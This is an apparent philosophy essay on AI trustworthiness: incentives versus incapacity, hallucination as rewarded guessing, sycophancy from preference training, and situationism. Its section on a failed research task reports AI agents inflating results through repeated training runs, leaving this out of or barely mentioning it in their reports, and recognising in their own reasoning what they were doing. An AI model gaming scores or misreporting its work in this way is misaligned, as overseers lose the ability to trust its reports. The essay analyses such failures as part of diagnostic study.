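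Zanotti and colleagues doubt that the absence of monitoring is enough to distinguish trust from reliance. They prefer a separate notion of trust for AI. Like trust between people, it involves vulnerability and requires more than reliability. With AI, they think the extra element includes fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. Their example is software that detects skin cancer, which may do very well in tests and still be risky for patients whose skin colour was rare in the training data. Some of these programs do perform significantly worse on dark skin. This incapacity of the software comes from choices that people made about the data.

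### Functions and obligations

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, reject the first premise. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and argue that an AI system gets its obligations from its functions. An AI system is maximally trustworthy for a task if and only if it has a maximally strong disposition to meet the obligations its functions give it for that task. The closer it comes to this, the more trustworthy it is. The context determines which tasks matter and how strong the disposition must be before we can call the system trustworthy without qualification.

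In their account, functions come from two sources. An artefact's *design function* is what its designer intended it to do. Something has an *etiological function* if things of its type did something beneficial in the past that helps explain why they still exist. This is why hearts have the function of pumping blood. A knife has both kinds of function, since its designer meant it to cut and earlier knives proved useful for cutting.

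Simion and Kelp use this distinction to deal with bad designs. A program for diagnosing cancer might be designed so that it crashes whenever it encounters an ordinary tumour. It would work exactly as its designer intended, but nobody would call it as trustworthy as a program that finds these tumours. They explain this by saying that diagnostic programs continue to exist because they recognise tumours, and that etiological functions override design functions when the two conflict. They think Hawley's theory has trouble with this case because, if a program's commitments come from its design, the program that crashes has kept all of them.

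This approach lets us attribute both incapacity and disposition to the system itself. It can also make some allowance for situational pressure, because Simion and Kelp define proper functioning by what works in normal conditions. An incentive would still belong to the company, but it could produce a disposition in the system. If a company designs an assistant to recommend funds that pay to be recommended, the assistant fulfils its design function but may fail in the function that made financial assistants worth having.

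The account is harder to apply to general-purpose chatbots. If people keep using a chatbot because it flatters them, flattery helps to explain why it still exists and might count as one of its functions. The chatbot would then be more trustworthy for flattering people well. Simion and Kelp could reply that flattery doesn't benefit users, but it may benefit the company, so they would have to say whose benefit counts. Ryan could object that a heart that fails to pump blood malfunctions but wrongs no one. Still, Simion and Kelp show that a system can be defective even when it meets its specification, which is useful for diagnosis whether or not we call the defect untrustworthiness.

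Their account also doesn't require deciding whether AI systems can make commitments. They say that, strictly speaking, AIs don't. Language models make this question more pressing because they can write "I have checked the fees". In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, Hawley explains that telling someone something is a test of trustworthiness because the speaker takes responsibility for its truth. We don't hold someone responsible for what she says in her sleep, whether it is true or false. A chatbot's sentence looks like an assertion, but it is hard to see how anyone could hold the chatbot itself responsible for it. A company that sells the chatbot as a financial adviser has a much clearer responsibility for what the chatbot tells clients. It is less controversial to say that a language model has a disposition, because a stable tendency doesn't require a mind. Testing can show whether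 a particular model has that tendency.

### The argument from uncertainty

Manzini and colleagues, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, give a different reason for applying the concept of trust to AI. They accept that AI systems have no inner motives or commitments and so cannot truly betray anyone. But they think reliance involves predicting something that behaves with law-like regularity, and AI systems often don't behave that way. The systems are complex and opaque, they learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, and they can depart from what their users or even their developers intended. Since uncertainty is essential to trust, Manzini and colleagues conclude that we can speak of trusting AI without pretending that it has a human psychology.

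This argument is not convincing as it stands. The weather is uncertain too, but we rely on it without trusting it, and the same could be true of an unpredictable AI system. Manzini and colleagues themselves note that uncertainty about people concerns whether their motives and commitments will hold, while uncertainty about AI comes from the system's properties and the environment where people use it. However, their method for sorting failures doesn't depend on this argument, and Ryan could use the method if he replaced "trust" with "reliance" wherever the word applied to the system.

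### Competence and alignment

Manzini and colleagues ask whether the assistant and its developer are each competent, and whether each is aligned with the user's values and interests. An assistant deserves trust if it can do what it is supposed to do and is aligned with its users. Developers need competence to build a capable assistant, and they need competence and the right motives and commitments to build an aligned one. The table gives an example of failure for each combination, adapted from their discussion.

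| | The assistant | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | It gives a plausible but false answer about money to a user who cannot check it | The company sells an assistant to people who need help living independently, but lacks the expertise to make it safe |
| Alignment | It gives compelling but unsafe medical advice because its training data came from an online forum for non-experts | The company makes it more likely to book flights and hotels from firms that have paid for access, while users think it follows their preferences |

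Competence corresponds to incapacity, but alignment combines several causes. Manzini and colleagues say alignment covers both benevolence and integrity in Mayer and colleagues' model, so it doesn't distinguish a developer tempted by money from one that never cared. The table has no separate category for situational pressure. Competence and alignment are also hard to tell apart in the assistant. Manzini and colleagues treat the medical example as accidental misalignment, but one could equally say that the assistant doesn't know enough medicine.

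The distinction between assistant and developer is more useful. The company behind the medical assistant presumably wants safe advice, so the system has departed from its developer's goals, whereas the travel assistant does what its developer wants. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the company would fix the failure if it knew about it and could do so cheaply. A company that would fix it may still have been incompetent, but one that would leave it alone is probably not aligned with its users. More testing would help the first company but wouldn't align the second with its users.

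Sometimes the system works well but the company using it is the problem. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) imagine a health insurer that uses an AI system, certified by independent agencies, to predict customers' illnesses and raise their premiums. They argue that a customer may still be justified in distrusting the system because the insurer has a financial incentive to overestimate the risks, even if it never does so. The distrust seems justified, but if the insurer's estimates are honest, it may not be well-grounded. Trust in an adviser who has secretly started taking bribes can likewise be justified without being well-grounded.

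### Three levels of evidence

Users seldom know enough to place a failure in the right part of the table, since the developer knows much more about what the system optimises for and which checks it has passed. Manzini and colleagues therefore want evidence at three levels:

- *The assistant's design.* Developers should test what the system can do and how people are affected by using it, and keep monitoring it after release.
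- *Organisational practices.* A company can publish its principles, have a team independent of the builders test its models, and make claims precise enough for others to prove false.
- *Third-party governance.* Auditors, regulators and professional bodies can check that the company's own monitoring is honest, and give users a way to seek redress.

Evidence about design isn't enough, partly because some behaviour appears only after many people have used a system in unexpected ways. Evidence about the company isn't enough either, because the company may have commercial reasons to hide problems and legitimate safety reasons to keep some information secret. Manzini and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a betrayal of customers' trust. Volkswagen had installed software that reduced its cars' emissions during official tests, so a good test result was no evidence of its honesty.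 Even evidence from all three levels is only a signal of trustworthiness, because some uncertainty about the system will remain.

### Can a company be untrustworthy?

Calling a developer untrustworthy assumes that a company can be untrustworthy, as well as the individuals who work there. In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, Hawley doubts that we need this idea. She argues that we can explain and justify much of how we treat groups by calling them reliable or unreliable. She thinks we would lose little by giving up the distinction between trustworthiness and reliability for groups, though we would lose a lot by giving it up for individuals. She doesn't claim to have shown that groups can't be trustworthy.

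Fricker (2023), in *Diagnosing Institutionalized 'Distrustworthiness'*, replies that we would lose the ability to diagnose some institutional failures properly. Her example is the Reid Technique, an interrogation method that is common in American police training and that researchers have linked to false confessions. She argues that the practice betrays the public's dependence on the police and the ethical commitments that go with it.

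The companion article *Institutionalized Testimonial Injustices* (Fricker, 2023) explains how the technique works. An interviewer first judges whether the suspect is lying. If the interviewer thinks so, a nine-step interrogation follows that presumes guilt. Police throughout the United States may legally lie to adult suspects, and after a confession they often close the case and overlook evidence of innocence. In one case, police falsely told seventeen-year-old Marty Tankleff that his father had briefly come out of a coma and named him as the attacker. Tankleff confessed, spent more than seventeen years in prison, and was eventually exonerated.

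A police force with faulty laboratory equipment might also convict innocent people, but better equipment would help. Better equipment wouldn't change the aim of officers using the Reid Technique, which is to get a confession from someone they have already judged guilty. Fricker says that an individual interrogator's private beliefs make little difference. In her view, an institution can have something like a character trait if its processes or ethos remain stable over time and would remain so in different circumstances. Britain changed its process after several notorious miscarriages of justice. Since 1993 its police have trained in a method called PEACE, which aims to find the facts and avoids heavy pressure.

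We can apply the same test to an imaginary AI company whose assistant recommends bad funds. If its engineers used an outdated list of fees and corrected it when customers complained, the company would be unreliable. In a second case, its managers approve each new version according to how much money partner funds bring in, and its complaints procedure records every bad recommendation as a user's mistake. The practice continues after the managers leave. On Fricker's account, this company would be distrustworthy even if its engineers all meant well, and correcting the list of fees wouldn't change that. A single rushed release wouldn't make a company distrustworthy, because it needn't reflect a stable process or ethos.

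Hawley could accurately say that the company is simply reliable at putting its partners first, and that may be all a client needs to know before choosing another assistant. But this leaves out that the company invited clients to depend on its advice. If it also promised to put them first, it broke a commitment, which Hawley herself counts as untrustworthy in a person. Fricker's case is therefore strongest against companies that make such promises. The comparison with the police is limited because a suspect in custody can't walk away, whereas a client can usually stop using an assistant. It would be closer if people came to need AI assistants to get healthcare or government benefits, which Manzini and colleagues raise as a possibility.

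## Telling incapacity from bad incentives

A client can't tell from a single bad recommendation whether the company behind it works from an outdated list of fees or puts its partners first. She can learn more by looking at many recommendations, or by seeing what happens to them when the company's earnings change. Four tests help separate incapacity from a bad incentive. They are easiest to apply to a human adviser, and most need some adapting for an AI system.

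### The four tests

One way to tell incapacity from bad incentives is to reward good work and see whether the agent then does the task well. A firm could stop an adviser's commission and offer her a bonus whenever an independent expert agrees with her choice of fund. If she starts choosing well, she already had the skill. If she still chooses badly, she probably lacks it, but she may not believe that the firm will pay, or, if she is under investigation for kickbacks, she may be choosing badly on purpose to look incompetent rather than corrupt. Bad incentives can also cause incapacity. An adviser who earns more by not understanding fee schedules has little reason to study them, and after ten years she may be unable to read one, however large the bonus.

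The next check is whether the errors favour someone. Careless reading should make some funds look too cheap and others too expensive, whereas commission should produce errors that favour the funds that pay it.

Another test is whether conduct changes when the reward changes. Jones imagines removing the reward to find out whether someone is trustworthy, but for diagnosis it is often enough to move it from one fund to another. Watson and Morgan's *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?* varied the reward in an online two-player game. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the game in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, which later adapted it for language models. Both players see pictures of blue and yellow circles and have two seconds to work out how many more there are of one colour than the other. The first player gets easy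 pictures. The second gets hard ones with the same answers, and then sees either advice from the first player or the answer the first player actually gave. The players win together in some games and compete in others.

Watson and Morgan found that competition favoured dishonest advice. The game helps distinguish incapacity from bad incentives because it records both what the first players believed and what they advised. Players whose own answers are wrong can't do the sum, but if their own answers are right and their advice is wrong, poor arithmetic doesn't explain the advice. We rarely see both in real life, but knowing which funds an adviser bought for her own pension would be informative.

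The last test is whether the agent signals the limits of its competence. An adviser who admits her limits is probably not motivated by the commission, since anyone who wants it has a reason to sound certain. This test is the least decisive of the four, because some people sound certain only because they don't realize how little they know.

### Incompetence as a moral failing

In *Moral Incompetence*, Morton gives several reasons not to treat incapacity as the innocent explanation. In one example, a professor called Ruth has just chaired the oral exam of a graduate student, Sam. He has passed, but the examiners agree that he isn't suited to research and should think about leaving. Ruth believes he needs to know this and wants to tell him kindly. She tells him in her office when she gives him the result, and he is so devastated that he falls into a dangerous depression.

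Anyone could mishandle one conversation like that, but Morton asks us to suppose that Ruth keeps doing it. Her intended kindness never comes across, and she doesn't realise this because she is too confident in her intentions to pay much attention to the results. She could have asked colleagues who knew Sam better, or begun by asking him about his plans. Nobody gains from her errors, and a reward for tact wouldn't help much, since she is already trying to be tactful, but she fails the fourth test. Morton says that she isn't a bad person but has a morally relevant fault, and that she may be more of a menace than someone who is slightly unkind.

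Another character, George, promises to recommend his friend Michael as the best person for a job. While Michael is away hiking, a friend of Wilma, another candidate, asks George to recommend her too. George has just been reading Wilma's excellent work, and he promises to write that no one could be better. He didn't foresee the trouble, and he may not find the best way out of it. His second promise is an example of the over-commitment that Hawley describes in *Trustworthiness*.

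George isn't stupid, and Morton thinks that intelligent people with good principles can still be persistently bad at moral problems. He compares this to riding a unicycle, which some people with decent balance and coordination can't do because they can't combine those abilities in the right way. The first test therefore has to cover the whole job, since an adviser may pass an exam on funds and still be unable to tell a frightened client that he can't afford to retire.

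Morton isn't sure that moral incompetence is a vice. We condemn cowards and unkind people, but we would rather take Ruth aside and suggest she learn more about her social limitations. He would prefer to call what she lacks an intellectual quality, though he doesn't think the label matters much. It seems more important that Ruth had plenty of evidence about her limits and ignored it. A new professor who had never given anyone bad news might hurt Sam just as badly without having the same fault.

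### Seven errors out of eight

We can put numbers on the second test. Suppose an AI assistant has made eight bad recommendations, and seven of them favoured a fund company that sponsors it. Before seeing these errors, we put the odds of a bad incentive rather than incapacity at 1 to 4. Assume that each error has a 50% chance of favouring the sponsor if the assistant is merely incapable, and a 90% chance if the sponsorship is to blame.

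An error that helps the sponsor is then 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely under the incentive as under incapacity. An error that hurts the sponsor is only 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as likely. Seven of the first kind and one of the second give a likelihood ratio of

1.8⁷ × 0.2 ≈ 12.2

Bayes' rule tells us to multiply the prior odds by this ratio. A quarter of 12.2 is about 3, so the odds are now about 3 to 1 in favour of the incentive, which is a probability of about 75%. The result is sensitive to a single error:

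| Errors favouring the sponsor, out of 8 | Likelihood ratio | Probability of an incentive |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 4% |
| 6 | 1.4 | 25% |
| 7 | 12 | 75% |
| 8 | 110 | 96% |

Finding that six out of eight errors help the sponsor barely moves the probability from its starting point of 20%, because we assumed that the incentive has a strong effect, and a strong effect should produce fewer exceptions. If we had assumed that 75% of errors would help the sponsor, the same finding would have given a ratio of about 2.8.

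The assumption about incapacity matters even more. If the sponsor sells most of the funds on the market, an assistant picking at random will often pick one of its funds. If 80% of an incapable assistant's errors would help the sponsor for this reason, the likelihood ratio for seven out of eight falls from 12 to about 1.1, and the pattern is almost no help in telling bad incentives from incapacity. The errors also have to be independent. If eight clients asked an assistant the same question and got the same wrong answer, that is closer to one error than eight. And we need all the bad recommendations, because a journalist looking for corruption may have collected only the ones that helped the sponsor.

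Even a careful count can't rule out skewed training data. If much of the text a model learns from about funds is the sponsor's marketing, the model may favour the sponsor without anyone having paid for that. Kalai and colleagues note that models can reproduce factual errors from their training data. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) similarly points out that a wrong answer can repeat a familiar human misconception rather than being a random guess.

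Suppose skewed data would also make 90% of errors favor the sponsor, and we initially thought skewed data as likely as the incentive. The eight errors are equally probable under either explanation, so we can't use them to tell the two apart. If the prior odds of incentive, skewed data and plain incapacity were 1 to 1 to 4, the probability of an incentive would be only about 43% after seven of the eight errors favored the sponsor.

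So we have to vary the reward. Suppose a rival takes over the sponsorship and every later error favours either the rival or the old sponsor. About 90% of these errors should favour the rival if money was responsible, but only about 10% if the data was. Each error in the rival's favour therefore multiplies the odds that money, rather than the data, was responsible by nine.

This is harder with an AI system, because signing a new contract doesn't change a model that the company has already trained. If the company trained it to favor the old sponsor's funds, it will probably keep favoring them, and we might wrongly blame the data. To vary the reward properly, someone has to train another version with a different reward, or change the instructions if those caused the bias. Outsiders usually can't do either, but they may be able to compare versions released before and after a change of sponsor.

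### How people infer knowledge and motive

People make similar inferences without doing the sums. Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, built a model of how young children do it. A child hears someone name an unfamiliar object and has to work out the object's real name, whether the speaker is knowledgeable, and whether the speaker is trying to help. If we write these as *s*, *k* and *h*, and the name the child hears as *l*, Bayes' rule gives

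P(s, k, h | l) ∝ P(l | s, k, h) × P(s) × P(k) × P(h)

The first term on the right is how likely the speaker would be to use that name if the child's guesses about all three were correct. The other terms are what the child believed beforehand. In the model, a knowledgeable speaker always believes the right name is right, and an ignorant one believes this of a name chosen at random. A helpful speaker will probably say the name they believe is right, and an unhelpful one will probably say a different one.

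With four possible names, an ignorant speaker will be right a quarter of the time. This is true even if the speaker is trying to mislead, because someone who doesn't know the right name can't deliberately avoid it. A knowledgeable speaker who wants to mislead will be right less often. So a worse-than-chance record is evidence of both knowledge and bad intent, much as a run of errors in a sponsor's favour is evidence of more than clumsiness.

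Shafto and colleagues compared the model with four published experiments on children. In one, a puppet looked under two cups to see which hid a sweet, and the experimenter warned the child that the puppet always told lies. Four-year-olds chose the cup that the puppet hadn't pointed to about 77% of the time, while three-year-olds went on trusting the puppet. With a mild initial assumption that people are helpful and knowledgeable, the model fitted the four-year-olds' answers across the experiments fairly well (a correlation of 0.82). Fitting the three-year-olds' answers required a much stronger assumption that people are helpful. Shafto and colleagues acknowledge that the younger children may not have understood the word "liar". But Eaves and Shafto (2017) looked at a much wider range of ages and again found clear development in reasoning about intent and no appreciable change in reasoning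 about knowledge.

The speakers in this model either help the child or try to mislead them. An adviser on commission doesn't particularly want her client to be wrong, and she would be delighted if the best fund also paid the most. The psychologist Kerem Oktar and colleagues deal with this kind of mixed motive in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025). They suppose that a speaker values each possible action *a* by the listener according to

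λ × R_L(a) + (1 − λ) × R_S(a)

where R_L is the listener's reward, R_S is the speaker's and λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for pure selfishness to 1 for pure altruism. If a selfish speaker will earn a large bonus from a recommendation, the bonus is enough to explain it, and the listener learns little about whether the product is any good. A benevolent speaker's recommendation remains informative.

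In their first experiment, 626 American adults imagined getting advice about a credit card, a house or a medicine. In the credit card version, the advice came from a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, who would earn a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants trusted the advice less as the bonus grew, but the bonus had less effect when they thought the adviser was benevolent. The model's average predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.94 or higher in all three scenarios. A much simpler rule, which subtracts the incentive from the benevolence, explained about as much of the variation.

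The second experiment, with 555 participants, distinguished the Bayesian model from the simple rule by giving the speaker and listener shared interests. The referral bonus, for example, was split between them. Larger bonuses made participants trust the advice more, as only the Bayesian model predicts. The researchers excluded 83 people who didn't understand that the speaker's and listener's rewards were linked, so the result may overstate how well people in general take shared interests into account. Participants also knew exactly what the speaker would earn, and in the credit card scenario the speaker always claimed to have done a lot of research. The experiments therefore show that people can make sensible use of an incentive they know about, but not that they can detect a hidden one or tell it apart from ignorance.

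A client might ask a language model to do this for her. Wu and colleagues gave models the same kinds of scenario, and those that answered without extended reasoning closely matched human judgments, with correlations above 0.9. But when they tested models on 300 real sponsored adverts from YouTube videos, the correlation with the rational model fell below 0.2. Prompts that drew attention to the speaker's intentions and incentives helped substantially. These results are from 2025 and newer models may do better, but a model that handles simple examples could still misjudge a real sales pitch.

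### Hallucination as guessing

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucinations are partly due to rewards, even though they look like a clear case of incapacity. The model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to answer only if it knew.

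Part of the explanation is ignorance. Nothing about a person reveals their birthday, so a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues show that models trained to imitate text will make errors of this kind even if the text contains no mistakes. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training.

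Kalai and colleagues attribute the model's guess to how developers test models, since ignorance doesn't explain why it gives a date instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with even a small chance of being right will therefore score more on average by guessing, as a student would in an exam without negative marking.

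The remedy they propose is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and state the confidence threshold *t* in the instructions. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is greater than zero, the score for abstaining, only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 30% sure has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 if it answers, so it should abstain. With no penalty, its expected score is 0.3, so it should guess. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but they suspect that an honest "I don't know" might still score below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

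Hallucination has two causes, which call for different remedies. When a model gives a wrong birthday, it lacks the correct date, which is incapacity, and its scoring favours guessing over abstaining, which is an incentive. Checking whether errors favour a sponsor would miss this incentive, because wrong birthdays don't favour anyone. The incentive makes the model answer when it should abstain much more often than it would if wrong answers were penalised.

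The argument proves that guessing is the best way to score well on such tests, but it doesn't show how much less models would hallucinate if the tests changed. Test scores affect a model only if developers train for them or use them to choose between versions. Human ratings can affect it more directly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training can reward the model for sounding sure.

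We can test whether a model can do better by telling it how confident it must be to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports such a test on Gemma 27B. Without a set threshold, the model tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 39%. When told to use a higher threshold, it abstained more often, though it gave its own confidence too little weight relative to the threshold. The model evidently had some ability to recognise a doubtful answer and withhold it. A threshold in the instructions isn't the same as a reward during training, but this result suggests that poor self-knowledge doesn't fully explain overconfident answers.

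Researchers also need to check that answers marked wrong are actually wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* warns that automatic marking can reject a correct answer because its wording isn't on the list of accepted answers.

### Are language models indifferent to the truth?

Some philosophers think it is too kind to describe language models as ignorant or guessing. Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech without concern for the truth. According to the University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, a politician who lies has to care enough about the truth to hide it, while one who bullshits may not know what is true and may only want to seem competent. Hicks and colleagues argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, agree that language models are bullshitters and not liars, because the models neither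 know nor care whether their output is true.

*When the Wrong AI Gets Called “Bullshit”* objects that this is a category error. Frankfurt was describing agents who can have beliefs and care about evidence. On this view, language models aren't such agents, so they can't be indifferent to the truth either. The objection resembles Ryan's argument about trust. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues on more practical grounds that calling the output bullshit undermines efforts to reduce the harm these systems do in higher education and hides ways they could be useful.

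We can test whether a model is indifferent to the truth. If its answers had no connection to the truth beyond sounding plausible, whether it answers a question shouldn't depend on how likely it is to be right. But whether Gemma answered did depend on its confidence. Kalai and colleagues also cite research showing that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answers are accurate. So it is too strong to say that models have no access to what is true.

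Defenders of the bullshit view can reply that using information about the truth isn't the same as caring about it. A student who bluffs in an exam also has a good idea of which answers he knows. That seems right, but it makes the word "bullshit" less useful for diagnosis. The student may bluff because the exam rewards it, and stop once the exam penalizes wrong answers. If a model does the same, we can reduce the bluffing by changing the reward, without first deciding whether the model cares about anything. If it keeps bluffing whatever the reward, indifference to the truth becomes a more plausible description.

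### How training can produce sycophancy

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Wu and colleagues connect it to training that prioritizes user satisfaction. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a separate reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

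Suppose a user writes that a fund with a 2% yearly fee is cheap. One possible answer agrees, and another explains that many similar funds cost far less. If people choose the agreeable answer in 55 out of 100 such comparisons, a reward model trained on their choices may learn to score agreement slightly higher. A language model that always produced the higher-scoring answer would then agree every time, even though people only slightly preferred it. Developers usually limit how far this training can go, so real models needn't be so extreme, but they can still learn to flatter users without anyone intending it.

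The company may not mind, because satisfied users come back. But sycophancy doesn't prove that a company put profit first, since the people comparing answers may not know enough about funds to notice the error. Wu and colleagues also suggest that models may follow a user's false belief because they fail to infer what the user wants. Someone who says that a fund is cheap may be hoping for a correction. Missing that would be an incapacity, rather like Ruth's.

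Asking the same question in three ways can separate some of these possibilities. A tester asks about the fee without giving an opinion, then asks again while claiming that it is low, and a third time while claiming that it is high. A model that gets the first question wrong may lack knowledge about fees. If it gets the first right and then agrees with both claims, it has the knowledge, and its errors follow the user's stated opinion. That doesn't show whether training on people's preferences created the habit, because the model could have learned it from text in which people agree with each other. To find out, developers would have to compare the model before and after that stage of training, or train a version with a reward for correcting users.

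### A failed research task

Incapacity and a bad incentive can show up in the same piece of work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a test of whether AI agents could do original machine learning research. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had to invent a new technique for improving a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a recent method developed by people, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen that method.

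Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much its technique slowed training. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both agents reported inflated results. They had repeated almost identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. If ten runs differ only by random variation, the best will on average score about one and a half standard deviations above the mean. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both reports also overstated how original the techniques were.

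The failure to find a good technique looks like incapacity, since the agents had a clear goal and plenty of resources, and success would have earned them a better score. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training data did better but still didn't fully solve the task. The exaggeration is different, because it all favoured the agents' scores. Both agents recognised in their recorded reasoning that the repeats would falsely inflate their results. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well.

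Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend. They say it is unclear how far it reflects intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Researchers could next vary the reward by telling some agents that only a fresh set of runs will count, and deducting points for any unreported repeats. If the exaggeration stopped, that would be good evidence that the scoring had encouraged it. If it continued, confusion would become more likely.

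Cheating also creates a problem for the first test, because offering a reward may draw out cheating instead of skill. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that Sol completes half the time. The result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that the estimate was about 11 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR didn't consider either number robust. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate the model's skill, because it might have been able to do the task honestly, while counting it as success can credit the model with skill it doesn't have.

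### Asking the model why

Asking the assistant why it recommended a fund would be much easier, and many models now write out their reasoning step by step before answering. But Martin and Mercer warn that these steps, like the answer itself, come from statistical prediction, so we shouldn't treat them as a literal record of how the model reached its answer. They add that people's explanations have a similar weakness, since someone may sincerely give a sensible reason for a decision that had quite different causes.

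If training rewarded answers that please the user, it may have shaped the model's explanations to please the user too. A sycophantic assistant may say yes both to a user who asks "You were only flattering me, weren't you?" and to one who asks "That was your honest view, wasn't it?"

An explanation helps with diagnosis only if different causes would tend to produce different explanations. An assistant that misread the fees might call its recommendation an honest mistake, but so might one whose developer trained it to favour a sponsor. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the explanation barely changes the odds. Fable 5's remark about fishing is better evidence, because it came up during the work and counted against the result the agent later reported. Even with that remark, Owen and Bye couldn't say whether the agent had meant to cheat.

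## Telling situational pressure from a settled disposition

The adviser who sold a bad fund on the morning her manager threatened her may have given in to pressure for the only time in her career. She may instead give in to anyone who pressures her, or she might have sold the fund without any threat. A client who knows only about that morning can't tell which is true. Some philosophers think the question is confused, because they doubt that people have settled characters.

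### Situationism

Situationism is the view that what people do usually depends more on their situation, real or perceived, than on their character. Upton (2009), in *Virtue Ethics and Moral Psychology*, describes how the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used this idea from social psychology against virtue ethics. Harman concluded that the evidence gives us no reason to believe in character traits, and that people who want to behave better should change their surroundings. He thought we believe in character because we are biased towards explaining what people do by what they are like.

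Doris took a more moderate view, based on a distinction that D'Cruz (2015) explains in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Moral Consequence of Consistency*. Someone's conduct is *stable* if they act the same way whenever a similar situation comes up, and *consistent* if they show a trait reliably across many kinds of situation. Doris thinks the experiments leave room for stability but not for consistency. He accepts "local" traits, such as being courageous when sailing in rough weather with friends. An adviser might similarly be honest whenever she has plenty of time, but a settled disposition has to show across a range of situations.

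In the experiment that philosophers discuss most, John Darley and Daniel Batson asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and give a talk on the Good Samaritan. On the way, each student passed someone who seemed to be in physical distress. Upton reports that 63% of the students with time to spare stopped to help, compared with 45% of those who were on time and 10% of those in a hurry.

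Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give another participant an electric shock each time he misremembered a pair of words. There were thirty shocks of increasing strength. The other participant was an actor and the shocks were fake. If a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter said things like "Please continue" or "The experiment requires that you continue". The actor screamed and, after 330 volts, pretended to be unconscious. Two-thirds of the volunteers gave him eight more shocks, up to 450 volts.

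Other experiments made much smaller changes to the situation. In a study by Alice Isen and Paula Levin, people who had just found a dime in a phone booth were 22 times more likely to help a woman who had dropped some papers. In another study D'Cruz lists, people were five times less likely to help an injured man when a loud lawnmower was running nearby.

### How good the evidence is

The dime experiment compared only 16 people who found a dime with 25 who didn't, and two attempts to repeat it in the 1970s failed to reproduce its result. Situationists also used to cite Philip Zimbardo's Stanford prison experiment, in which students playing guards abused students playing prisoners. In 2019 Thibault Le Texier showed from the experiment's archives that the researchers had coached the guards, so the experiment is poor evidence of what an ordinary person does when simply given a uniform.

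Milgram's result has held up better. In 2009 Jerry Burger repeated the procedure but stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons. He found that 70% of volunteers were ready to go on, compared with 82.5% at the same point in Milgram's version. However, Gina Perry's research in Milgram's archives suggests that many of his volunteers doubted the shocks were real. Darley and Batson's striking result comes from only forty students.

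These experiments also don't establish that people lack consistent characters. Each seminarian passed the person in distress once, so Darley and Batson never saw how the same student behaved in two situations. Of the students with time to spare, 63% helped, compared with 10% of those in a hurry. If the groups were alike to begin with, at least 53 in every 100 students would have helped only when they had time. Hurry therefore made a difference to most of them, but up to 47 could have behaved the same way in both situations, with up to 10 helping and up to 37 walking past.

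### Does situationism rule out trust?

Doris has some advice for married people whose flirtatious colleague invites them to dinner. They should decline, because they can value fidelity sincerely and still doubt that they will act on it after some wine. D'Cruz calls this *hedging*, which means paying a cost now to protect yourself against an outcome you fear, as a farmer does by selling a crop before the harvest. He accepts situationism for the sake of argument and asks what it would do to trust. His argument runs roughly as follows:

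1. To trust someone is to make yourself vulnerable to them and to expect them to come through even if circumstances change, unless the change would excuse them.
2. If situationism is true, hardly anyone is reliable across such changes, and the changes that matter can be too trivial for anybody to list in advance.
3. A situationist therefore has reason to hedge against almost everyone.
4. Hedging against someone because you doubt their reliability is incompatible with trusting them.

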